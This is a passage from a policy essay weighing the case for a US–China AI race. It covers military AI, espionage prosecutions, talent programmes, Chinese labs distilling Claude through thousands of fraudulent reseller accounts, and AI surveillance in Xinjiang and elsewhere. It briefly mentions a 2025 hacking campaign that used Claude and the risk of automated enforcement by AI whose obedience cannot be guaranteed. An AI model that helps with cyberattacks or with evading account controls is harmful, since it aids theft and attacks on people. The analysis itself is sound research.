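Graylin also objects that rivals would copy the technology. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and he argues that software is harder to guard than uranium. He concludes that even a superintelligence would give the United States an advantage of only weeks or months, unless the country were willing to use the system untested in an all-out attack.

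Recursive self-improvement is the best answer to the claim that a short lag must be harmless. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of the same number of months contains much more progress. If China stayed seven months behind while AI made American research ten times as fast, those seven months would contain almost six years of progress at the old rate. China could keep copying American advances with the same delay and still face an opponent with far better weapons designs and cyber tools.

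It does not show that the gap would last or that an army could use it in time. Chinese labs might automate their own research soon afterwards, and American labs could hit the bottlenecks that Arbel and Tokson expect. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a leader would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did. To gain one, the leader would need a sudden jump in capability, a way to turn it into working weapons before others caught up, and a way around nuclear retaliation. Superintelligence makes each of these easier to imagine, but the leader would need all three.

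### How much depends on AGI

Much of the military case for caring about AI does not depend on AGI. The systems used in Iran and the Claude model that Chinese spies used in 2025 were both well short of it. Such AI could affect whether an invasion fleet reaches Taiwan, how long the island's networks keep working and how many missiles hit American ships. That is enough to support the military part of the third premise and to reject the comparison with cars or prescription drugs.

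The military case for a race gives limited support to the idea that being a few months ahead in frontier models matters most. If American forces can fight with a model that is 20 months old, then good data, trained staff and drone factories probably matter more than having the top-ranked model. Cyber is the main exception, since a new model can be useful within days of its release. The argument that a lead of a few months could be decisive depends on AGI or something close to it, a rapid acceleration in research, and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence.

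Even a small chance of that outcome would be good reason to care about it, because the loss would be so large. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the possibility seriously but consider an all-out race dangerous in itself. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare its forces to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Much of this would be useful in a war over Taiwan even if AGI never arrived.

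## Talent programmes and espionage cases as evidence of intent

China's published plans are fairly good evidence that its leaders want to be at the front in AI. American officials often cite China's recruitment of scientists from American universities and the secrets Chinese companies obtain from American companies, which sound more damning. A state campaign to steal American AI would be strong evidence of intent, because the Chinese state would be risking sanctions and the loss of foreign partners. But plenty of people in China would like to have Google's technology for their own reasons, and their thefts would look much the same from the outside.

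### Four activities that people call espionage

*Lawful recruitment* means hiring scientists from abroad with an offer they are free to refuse. *Undisclosed foreign funding* means taking a foreign salary or grant and hiding it from an employer or funding agency that asked about it. The offence is hiding the money, and the research may be entirely open. *Trade-secret theft for private gain* means taking a company's confidential know-how to make money, for instance by founding a rival. *Economic espionage* means taking such know-how to benefit a state.

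To prove economic espionage, American prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They need not show that the government sponsored or coordinated it, as a federal judge ruled in a decision reported by Courthouse News. An engineer who steals files in the hope of impressing Beijing can be guilty even if no Chinese official has heard of him. A conviction for economic espionage may therefore be better evidence of the thief's intent than of the state's.

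### What the talent programmes offer

The Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages officials' careers, launched the Thousand Talents programme in 2008. China had been losing many of its best science graduates to foreign universities, and the programme aimed to attract about 2,000 leading researchers and entrepreneurs within five to ten years. By 2017 it had recruited more than 7,000. Recruits typically received a bonus of 1 million yuan (about $150,000), several million more for research, and help with housing and schools. A separate branch, Young Thousand Talents, recruited scientists under 40.

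Most of the problems began with recruits who took part-time posts and kept their jobs abroad. *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, a 2019 report by a US Senate subcommittee, found terms in the contracts it examined that gave Chinese institutions rights to the recruit's results. Other terms encouraged recruits to hide the arrangement or to set up a "shadow lab" in China that duplicated their American work. These terms are better evidence of bad intent than the bonuses, because a government that only wanted its scientists back would have no reason to hide the deal from their employers.

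Chinese institutions stopped publicising the programme in 2018, as American investigations multiplied. In August 2023 Reuters reported that a programme called Qiming, overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had replaced it. Qiming offers signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and subsidies for buying a home. It covers sensitive fields such as chips and doesn't publish the names of its recruits. The secrecy could mean that Qiming's recruiters are making improper requests, or just that they want to protect recruits from FBI scrutiny.

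The best study of recruits is *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?*, which Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published in *Science* in 2023. It found that the programme attracted very good young scientists but generally not the very best. After moving to China, the recruits published more than comparable scientists who stayed abroad. The gain came mainly in papers on which they were the last author, usually the head of the laboratory, and in fields where they had more money and larger teams. Counting papers can't detect stolen secrets, so the study can't rule out theft by some recruits. But it does show that a government could reasonably pay for the programme without expecting anyone to steal anything.

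The United States recruits AI researchers more successfully than China does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Few people would call those salaries evidence of hostile intent. Recruitment shows that a country wants good scientists, which China's plans already make clear.

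### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China was by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages about the data centres where Google trains its models, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors told the jury that he copied documents into Apple's Notes app and turned them into PDFs, Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports.

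While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and his presentations cited China's national AI policies. In late 2023 he applied to a talent plan in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

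When prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, the Justice Department said in a statement that he was working to enrich himself and two Chinese companies. In February 2025, a second indictment charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge, Vince Chhabria, let the espionage counts go to trial but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

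In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. An FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets on behalf of China's government, and FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) described the verdict the same way.

That description is now out of date. On 20 August Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give anyone in the government the secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage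 by US judge* (2026). By then he had finished copying the files from Google's network. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude from the ruling that timing, and even a thief's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent.

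On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The sentence was light, given that Ding had faced up to ten years on each theft count. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing against his conviction.

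In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as a Beijing start-up investor and three of the investor's affiliates. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers anyone who engages in or benefits from significant trade-secret theft. The government can impose sanctions under it without proving its case to a jury, so they add nothing to the evidence that the Chinese state was involved.

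Ding's case belongs under trade-secret theft for private gain, but it can also be read in a more worrying way. Ding expected Chinese investors and officials to reward someone who could reproduce Google's supercomputer. A government that pays generously for results and doesn't ask where they came from can encourage theft without ordering it. That would make Beijing partly responsible, but encouraging theft is different from directing a campaign, and the American government could respond differently, for example by penalising the companies that profit.

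### Other chip and technology cases

Courts have convicted other people of stealing chip and AI technology, usually on charges that didn't involve a foreign government. In 2022 Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from Apple's self-driving car project before leaving for a Chinese carmaker. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, received 46 months in prison for stealing technology used to detect missile launches, according to the Justice Department. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, which doesn't require proof that the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal chip-design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

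The American government has also struggled to prove a case against a Chinese state-owned company. In July 2026 prosecutors dropped their economic espionage case against Pangang Group after 15 years. They dropped it "with prejudice", so they can't bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. State ownership would have made the link to the government much easier to establish than it was for a start-up like Ding's.

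### The record of the China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prioritise trade-secret theft and economic espionage cases connected with China. The department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case or published a complete list, so the best count comes from journalists. In December 2021, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage.

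Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers both trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that prosecutors accused an academic of hiding ties to China. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. The share is low partly because some of the accused were hackers in China whom no American court could try, and other cases were still pending.

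Prosecutors had the least success with the research-integrity cases, and neither Gang Chen nor Anming Hu should be counted as a Chinese spy. Federal agents arrested Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for Department of Energy funding. They dropped the case a year later, after officials there indicated that the department had not required him to disclose the affiliations. Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, stood trial for allegedly hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him because there was no evidence that he had intended to defraud the agency.

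In December 2021, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents programme and failing to report income from a Chinese university. The case is a clear example of undisclosed foreign funding, but prosecutors never accused him of passing on secrets, so the verdict isn't evidence that China used him to steal technology.

Two convictions from the same period are stronger evidence of intent. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, invited an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk at a Chinese university and then pressed him for details of the company's jet engines. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, an American jury convicted him of attempted economic espionage in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, stole formulas for coating the inside of drinks cans and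 applied to the Thousand Talents programme while planning to produce the coatings in China. A jury convicted her of economic espionage, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. Her case shows that a talent programme can play a part in theft, but not that officials asked her to steal.

The Justice Department closed the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one name had helped create the impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

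Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in late 2021 and early 2022 for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States, 42% were afraid to conduct research there and 61% had thought about leaving. The respondents were volunteers, and frightened people may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower. Even so, the China Initiative may have helped China recruit researchers, which was the aim of the Thousand Talents programme. This is a serious problem for anyone who believes in the race, because a country that frightens off a large share of its researchers is less likely to stay ahead in AI.

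### Copying models from the outside

A company can acquire some of a rival's abilities without recruiting its staff or stealing its files. In the main example, Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of distillation through 16 million exchanges using fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives separate details for each lab.

| Lab | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic identified it |
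|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | AI agents, coding and computer vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of tools | Account data, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

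DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most, accounts for less than 1% of the total, and MiniMax for about four-fifths of it.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If Anthropic closed an account, the reseller replaced it. The labs sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one skill, then trained their models on the answers. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced worked examples for training its models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

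Anthropic has an interest in this story because it competes with these labs, supports export controls, and argues that distillation explains Chinese progress that might otherwise suggest the controls aren't working. But others have reported similar activity. Just Security describes attempts to extract capabilities from Google's Gemini. It also reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it may seem, because the web contains a lot of text written by American chatbots, and a model can learn to identify itself this way from that text.

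The US government made the same accusation in an April memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and again in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had named, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. But they did not say that Beijing was directing it, only that it was "likely with Chinese government awareness", as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct. The agencies would have had strong reason to report orders from Beijing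 if they had good evidence of any, so their caution suggests that they did not.

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, but the Chinese government responded to the accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry calls them groundless, describes distillation as a common and neutral technique, and says that American companies have distilled Chinese models too. The ministry had made the same arguments in an earlier reply about Moonshot. CSET's translation of that reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes in its introduction that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries distil.

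The ministry is right that distillation is common. Labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and American AI companies face lawsuits over their use of other people's work. But while many of the Chinese models are open-weight, Anthropic had barred the Chinese labs from using Claude at all, so thousands of fake accounts are hard to describe as normal business.

It is less clear how much the Chinese labs depend on distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests treating distillation today as one form of synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have plenty of their own data. If that is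 right, the agencies' talk of a "core" strategy is overstated, at least for the industry as a whole.

### How far the evidence should move anyone

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, helps to show what these cases can prove. In this example, someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the Chinese state is directing a campaign to steal American AI. The numbers that follow are also made up for illustration.

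Suppose that prosecutions like Ding's would be 90% likely if there were a state-directed campaign and 60% likely if there weren't. Imagine 100 possible worlds, 50 with a campaign and 50 without. The prosecutions would appear in 45 of the first group and 30 of the second. Seeing them should therefore raise the estimated probability of a campaign only from 50% to 60% (45/75), even though they fit that hypothesis very well.

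Suppose another piece of evidence would be 50% likely with a state-directed campaign and 5% likely without one. It would appear in 25 of the 50 worlds with a campaign and 2.5 of the 50 without, so the probability of a campaign rises to 25/27.5, or 91%. Even if there was a campaign, this evidence was less likely to turn up than the prosecutions, but it counts for much more because it would be so unlikely without one.

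Most of the evidence about AI, including the prosecutions, would exist even if nobody in Beijing had ordered anything. There would still be cases like Ding's, because American companies hold valuable secrets and employ many engineers with ties to China, Chinese investors will pay for what those engineers know, and the FBI is looking for this kind of theft. People would still apply to talent programmes, which offer a lot of money, and labs short of compute would still use distillation, which saves them a great deal of work. The collapsed cases against Chen and Hu are not evidence of a campaign at all.

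A long list of weak cases can't easily make up for the weakness of each one. If five prosecutions were independent and each had the strength of the first example, together they would raise the probability from 50% to 88%. But they aren't independent, because the same commercial incentives and policy of looking for Chinese thieves lie behind all of them. Each case after the first few therefore adds very little evidence.

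Xu's conviction is the second kind of evidence, since it is very hard to explain why an intelligence officer would question an engineer about jet engines unless the state wanted the answers. The guilty pleas of two men sentenced in October 2026 are also evidence of this kind. They had links to China's intelligence service and took part in attempts to recruit American military personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case*. Neither case concerned AI. The closest AI example is the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude. Anthropic attributed it to a state-sponsored group, but no court has tested that claim.

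A state that sends intelligence officers to steal jet engine technology would probably do the same for AI, which its leaders now treat as a higher priority, so it is reasonable to start above even odds. Someone who started at 70% and saw only the weaker kind of evidence would end up at about 78%. Going much higher would take evidence that the public record on AI doesn't yet contain, such as payments from a ministry to a thief, instructions from an intelligence officer, or an economic espionage conviction with proof of state direction that survived a judge's review.

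The first premise of the case for the race doesn't depend on evidence of theft or recruitment, because China's leaders could intend to lead in AI without stealing anything. The thefts matter more to how long an American lead can last. Google's chip designs would be equally useful to the PLA whether an intelligence officer stole them or an engineer took them to start a company, so American labs have good reason to guard their secrets even if Beijing never ordered a theft.

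## Whether AI strengthens authoritarian rule inside China

The Chinese Communist Party closely monitored people long before it had computers. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how it relied on workplaces, secret political files and a registration system that tied people to their home districts. These methods worked less well once people began moving around the country for work after 1979, and since about 2000 the police have been building digital replacements. If AI makes those replacements much more effective, it could affect the political freedom of 1.4 billion people even without a war.

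*Entrenchment* means that a government becomes harder to remove or resist. AI could entrench the Party by helping it monitor more people than officers could follow, filter what they say to each other, and predict protests so that police arrive first. It could also do work that now takes many police and censors. Dictatorships have collapsed when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and a government that needs fewer enforcers has fewer people who might refuse an order.

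### From a phone to a police visit in Xinjiang

The best-documented system is in Xinjiang, a north-western region where the government began a campaign of mass detention against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in late 2016. By credible estimates, its "political education" camps held up to one million people. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, built by China Electronics Technology Group, the state firm that won 90 of the PLA's AI contracts. Human Rights Watch obtained a 2017 version of the officers' phone app and had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it. The researchers couldn't log in, so they learned much more about the tasks officers receive through the app than about the central computers.

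The platform first collects data from cameras that recognise faces, sensors that pick up the identifying numbers of nearby phones, and petrol stations that record who is driving. Officers add details such as a person's height and blood type, and the platform links everything to the person's national identity number.

The platform then looks for anything it treats as abnormal. It flags cases where the person buying petrol isn't the car's registered owner, as well as people who use an unusual amount of electricity, stay abroad "too long" or have a phone that drops off the network. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

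An officer then receives an "investigative mission" on the app. In an electricity case, the officer asks for an explanation, picks one from a menu, such as renovation or new appliances, and reports whether the police should investigate further. The process is faster at checkpoints, where equipment in the gate can read a phone without its owner knowing. Depending on the alert, officers are to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

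A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after his release from a police detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and the police advised him to avoid public places. After a second alarm, at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks.

The technology was fairly crude. Much of the platform appeared to run on simple "if a, then b" rules, and it created an enormous amount of work. Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor people in their homes, and some were exhausted. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, so it helped the government control its enforcers as well as the public.

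The system also made mistakes, though even an inaccurate system can frighten people into obedience. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk, while police had orders to follow the system without question.

### What happened after police bought facial recognition

Xinjiang shows how surveillance works, but not whether AI reduces resistance, because the government was also detaining people there on a huge scale. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best attempt to measure the effect of AI itself. It combines data on 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. It matches the contracts to 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI.

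They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy more AI. They compared each prefecture (an administrative area below a province) with itself over time and found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely increased before the unrest rose.

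Something else, such as an economic slump, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but gives police no obvious reason to buy software. They used an algorithm to choose the combinations of weather conditions and same-day unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest. When they counted only this predicted unrest, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

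It was harder to tell whether the AI reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. The economists tested whether weather that tends to bring unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations where police had an average stock of AI, and by about 0.69, a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation larger. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the weather's effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference.

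AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on unrest, which counts against the possibility that the places that bought AI were just better governed.

This is good evidence that police AI helps to contain unrest, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Unlike the weather, the police's earlier purchases weren't random, and the result for facial recognition alone is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. Extra AI made almost no difference in average weather, so it seems to limit flare-ups rather than make a place calmer in general. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

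They also found some evidence that AI reduces the need for enforcers. Police departments that bought it hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol.

The other half of the study concerns innovation. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49%. Around half were for commercial customers. They also gained more than companies that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. One likely reason is that police work gives companies access to huge amounts of data, which they can use to improve their other products.

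Repression can therefore help pay for technological progress, which then makes repression easier. This is some evidence against the view that dictatorship will hold back Chinese AI. But the study covers only facial recognition, and it can't show whether the contracts drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI. Police video is well suited to training facial recognition software, but police files would probably be much less useful for training a general language model.

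### Courts and censors since 2023

Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute looked at newer systems in a report funded by the Human Rights Foundation. In Shanghai's Pudong district, a "City Brain" reportedly draws on at least 290,000 cameras. One town in the district asked for software to monitor crowds and raise an alarm, and to spot illegally parked cars. A newspaper run by China's Ministry of Public Security reported that Hangzhou's version recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

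Shanghai's prosecutors also use AI. The 206 System, built by iFlytek, reviews evidence and estimates how dangerous a suspect is from more than 50 variables, including occupation and credit history. Defence lawyers learn what it recommends but not how it produces its recommendations. Another Shanghai system checks prosecutors' decisions. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case it recommends pursuing, or to seek probation where it recommends prison, must explain why and fill in an approval form.

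Ryan and colleagues warn that some of these capabilities may be exaggerated, since both the sellers and the officials who buy the systems have reason to overstate them. Chinese courts also lacked independence before they had AI, and the researchers see AI as worsening an existing danger rather than creating a new one.

AI already carries out much of China's online censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds. The law requires companies to censor their own users, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance can sell censorship software to smaller firms. But a review of more than 100 job advertisements found that companies still wanted human reviewers with "political acumen", because software is poor at detecting satire, coded language and changes in what the Party considers sensitive. Most commercial models also perform badly in Uyghur and Tibetan, so the state is paying for models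 that can monitor those languages.

European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that a Politburo study session in November 2025 endorsed using AI to control the internet. Ryan went further in a CIVICUS interview published in March 2026, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*. The interview isn't independent confirmation of the 2025 report, since Ryan was the report's lead author. There is good evidence that AI deletes what people write, but much less that it changes what they believe.

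### The argument that a dictatorship could become permanent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes much further in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that superintelligence could remove nearly everything that has threatened dictators. AI systems could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty, and robotic police and soldiers would obey the ruler without question, so neither a revolt nor a coup could succeed.

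In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that powerful AI could make global totalitarianism possible. He is most concerned about China's government, because it is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, though he accepts that the Chinese people are its most likely victims. He recommends export controls on chips, which would also hold back his company's Chinese competitors.

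Making a regime permanent is much harder than making it last longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year. Its chance of surviving a century would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If surveillance reduced the annual risk by a quarter, to 1.5%, that chance would rise to 22%. For a 90% chance of surviving the century, the annual risk would have to fall to about 0.1%, a twentieth of the original figure. Neither the evidence from Xinjiang nor the facial-recognition study suggests an effect near that large.

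Aschenbrenner could reply that those systems still needed people, while his argument is about systems that don't. This is the most worrying part of his case. Dictators often fall to insiders, and the official who runs an ordinary surveillance system could turn it against the leader. Fully automated enforcement would remove that official, but the leader would then depend on AI that reliably obeyed him, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. He would also still grow old and could lose a war.

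### Bad data and blind rulers

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could weaken autocracies by reinforcing their rulers' false beliefs. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased algorithm can protest and have some chance of getting it changed. An autocracy silences those people, so its leaders may never learn that the algorithm is wrong.

Repression could lead dictators to make bad decisions even before AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a ruler, who then chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones. In the model, their bad advice makes serious mistakes more likely.

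AI could make the problem worse if it is trained on data that repression has already distorted. Former Xinjiang residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to their families or on social media, so a model trained on messages like theirs would detect very little discontent. The 206 System was trained on past cases and would have had few examples of innocent defendants, because Chinese courts rarely acquit. Prosecutors counted only 418 acquittals in 2024.

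But censorship and fear distort data on what people think much more than data on where they are, because a camera can identify someone who would never answer a survey honestly. A government could therefore badly misjudge the public mood and still catch the people who organise a protest.

In late 2022, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. AI helped police track down even some who had covered their faces, and officers warned them at home not to do it again. But surveillance hadn't stopped the protests from starting, and the government still dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks.

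Farrell and colleagues are probably right that AI won't make autocrats wise, but a deluded ruler with efficient police can still do a lot of damage before losing power, including by starting a war.

### Whether policing needs the best AI

The evidence suggests that entrenching authoritarian rule doesn't require the world's best AI, so an American lead may do little to protect people in China. Xinjiang's platform did enormous harm with simple rules and a lot of labour. China was hardly behind in facial recognition, where Chinese companies held the top four places in an American government accuracy test cited by Beraja and colleagues. Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 to its City Brain in February 2025, although better American models existed.

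More capable models would still help the Party. It could use them to catch jokes that now get past the censors, or to follow private conversations in Uyghur. But their usefulness for this depends on how capable they are, not on how they rank against American models. A model that detects a coded insult to Xi is just as useful to a censor if an American company had a better one six months earlier.

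Limiting China's access to chips might do more to hinder repression than staying ahead in AI would, because reading every message in a country of 1.4 billion people takes a great deal of compute. Chip controls could make this surveillance slower or more expensive, but they would do little about the cameras and simpler software already in use. The risk that AI will entrench authoritarian rule is therefore a good reason to worry about the Chinese state using it, but a weaker reason to think that a US win in the race would make Chinese people freer.

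AI could concentrate power in democracies too. Amodei wants legal limits on AI surveillance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies avoid uses of AI that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder also notes that Anthropic supplies Claude to classified networks through partners including Palantir, whose software helps American immigration authorities track down migrants.

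Ryan and colleagues argue that AI usually harms people's rights in democracies through neglect, and in China by design. This is too generous to democracies, since an elected government can also want to spy on its critics. The more important difference is that Americans can sue, publish what they find and vote the government out. A president who wanted to ignore the courts or an election would still need thousands of officials, police and soldiers to cooperate. AI that could replace them would weaken that protection in the United States as well as in China, even if the United States had built it first.

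## Whether Chinese AI leadership would spread authoritarian governance abroad

People who see US–China AI competition as a race often say that the leading AI power will shape how other countries govern themselves, so Chinese leadership would make the world less free. A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) compares Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which was affordable and worked, so American carriers kept buying it after a congressional warning in 2012.

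Chinese AI could spread authoritarian government through surveillance equipment, technical standards, international institutions, and open-weight models that carry China's political restrictions. Each of these supports the claim only if it brings political influence that changes how the receiving government behaves. The claim is an argument for racing only if an American lead in AI would also prevent that change.

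### Surveillance equipment

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 deals for facial recognition and similar systems between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. The economists, who also studied police purchases inside China, started with the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report on these systems. They then searched surveillance companies' websites and press coverage for more sales, and each one was checked by hand.

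China was the largest exporter, with 250 of the deals, or 15%, but it didn't dominate the market. The United States made 215. In "smart city" systems, which link cameras and other sensors across a city, China made 158 deals and Germany came second with 124. These figures count announced deals rather than their value, because the economists could find a price for only about 5% of them.

Autocracies and weak democracies might buy Chinese surveillance AI just because they buy a lot of Chinese technology, so the economists compared these purchases with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and lasers. Relative to that trade, these governments were about 22 percentage points more likely than others to buy surveillance AI from China, but there was no detectable difference in their chance of buying it from the United States. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern, and surveillance AI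 was the only advanced technology that China sold disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies.

Even so, these governments made most of their surveillance AI deals with non-Chinese companies. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the main sample made 8.5 deals, 2.2 with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones.

Fighting crime gives many governments an ordinary reason to buy Chinese surveillance systems. Huawei sells its "safe city" packages of cameras, software and police control rooms mainly as crime-fighting tools. A 2020 Brookings report by Sheena Chestnut Greitens found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance systems, as were countries of strategic importance to Beijing. But a system that tracks robbers can also track opposition politicians. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials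 in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

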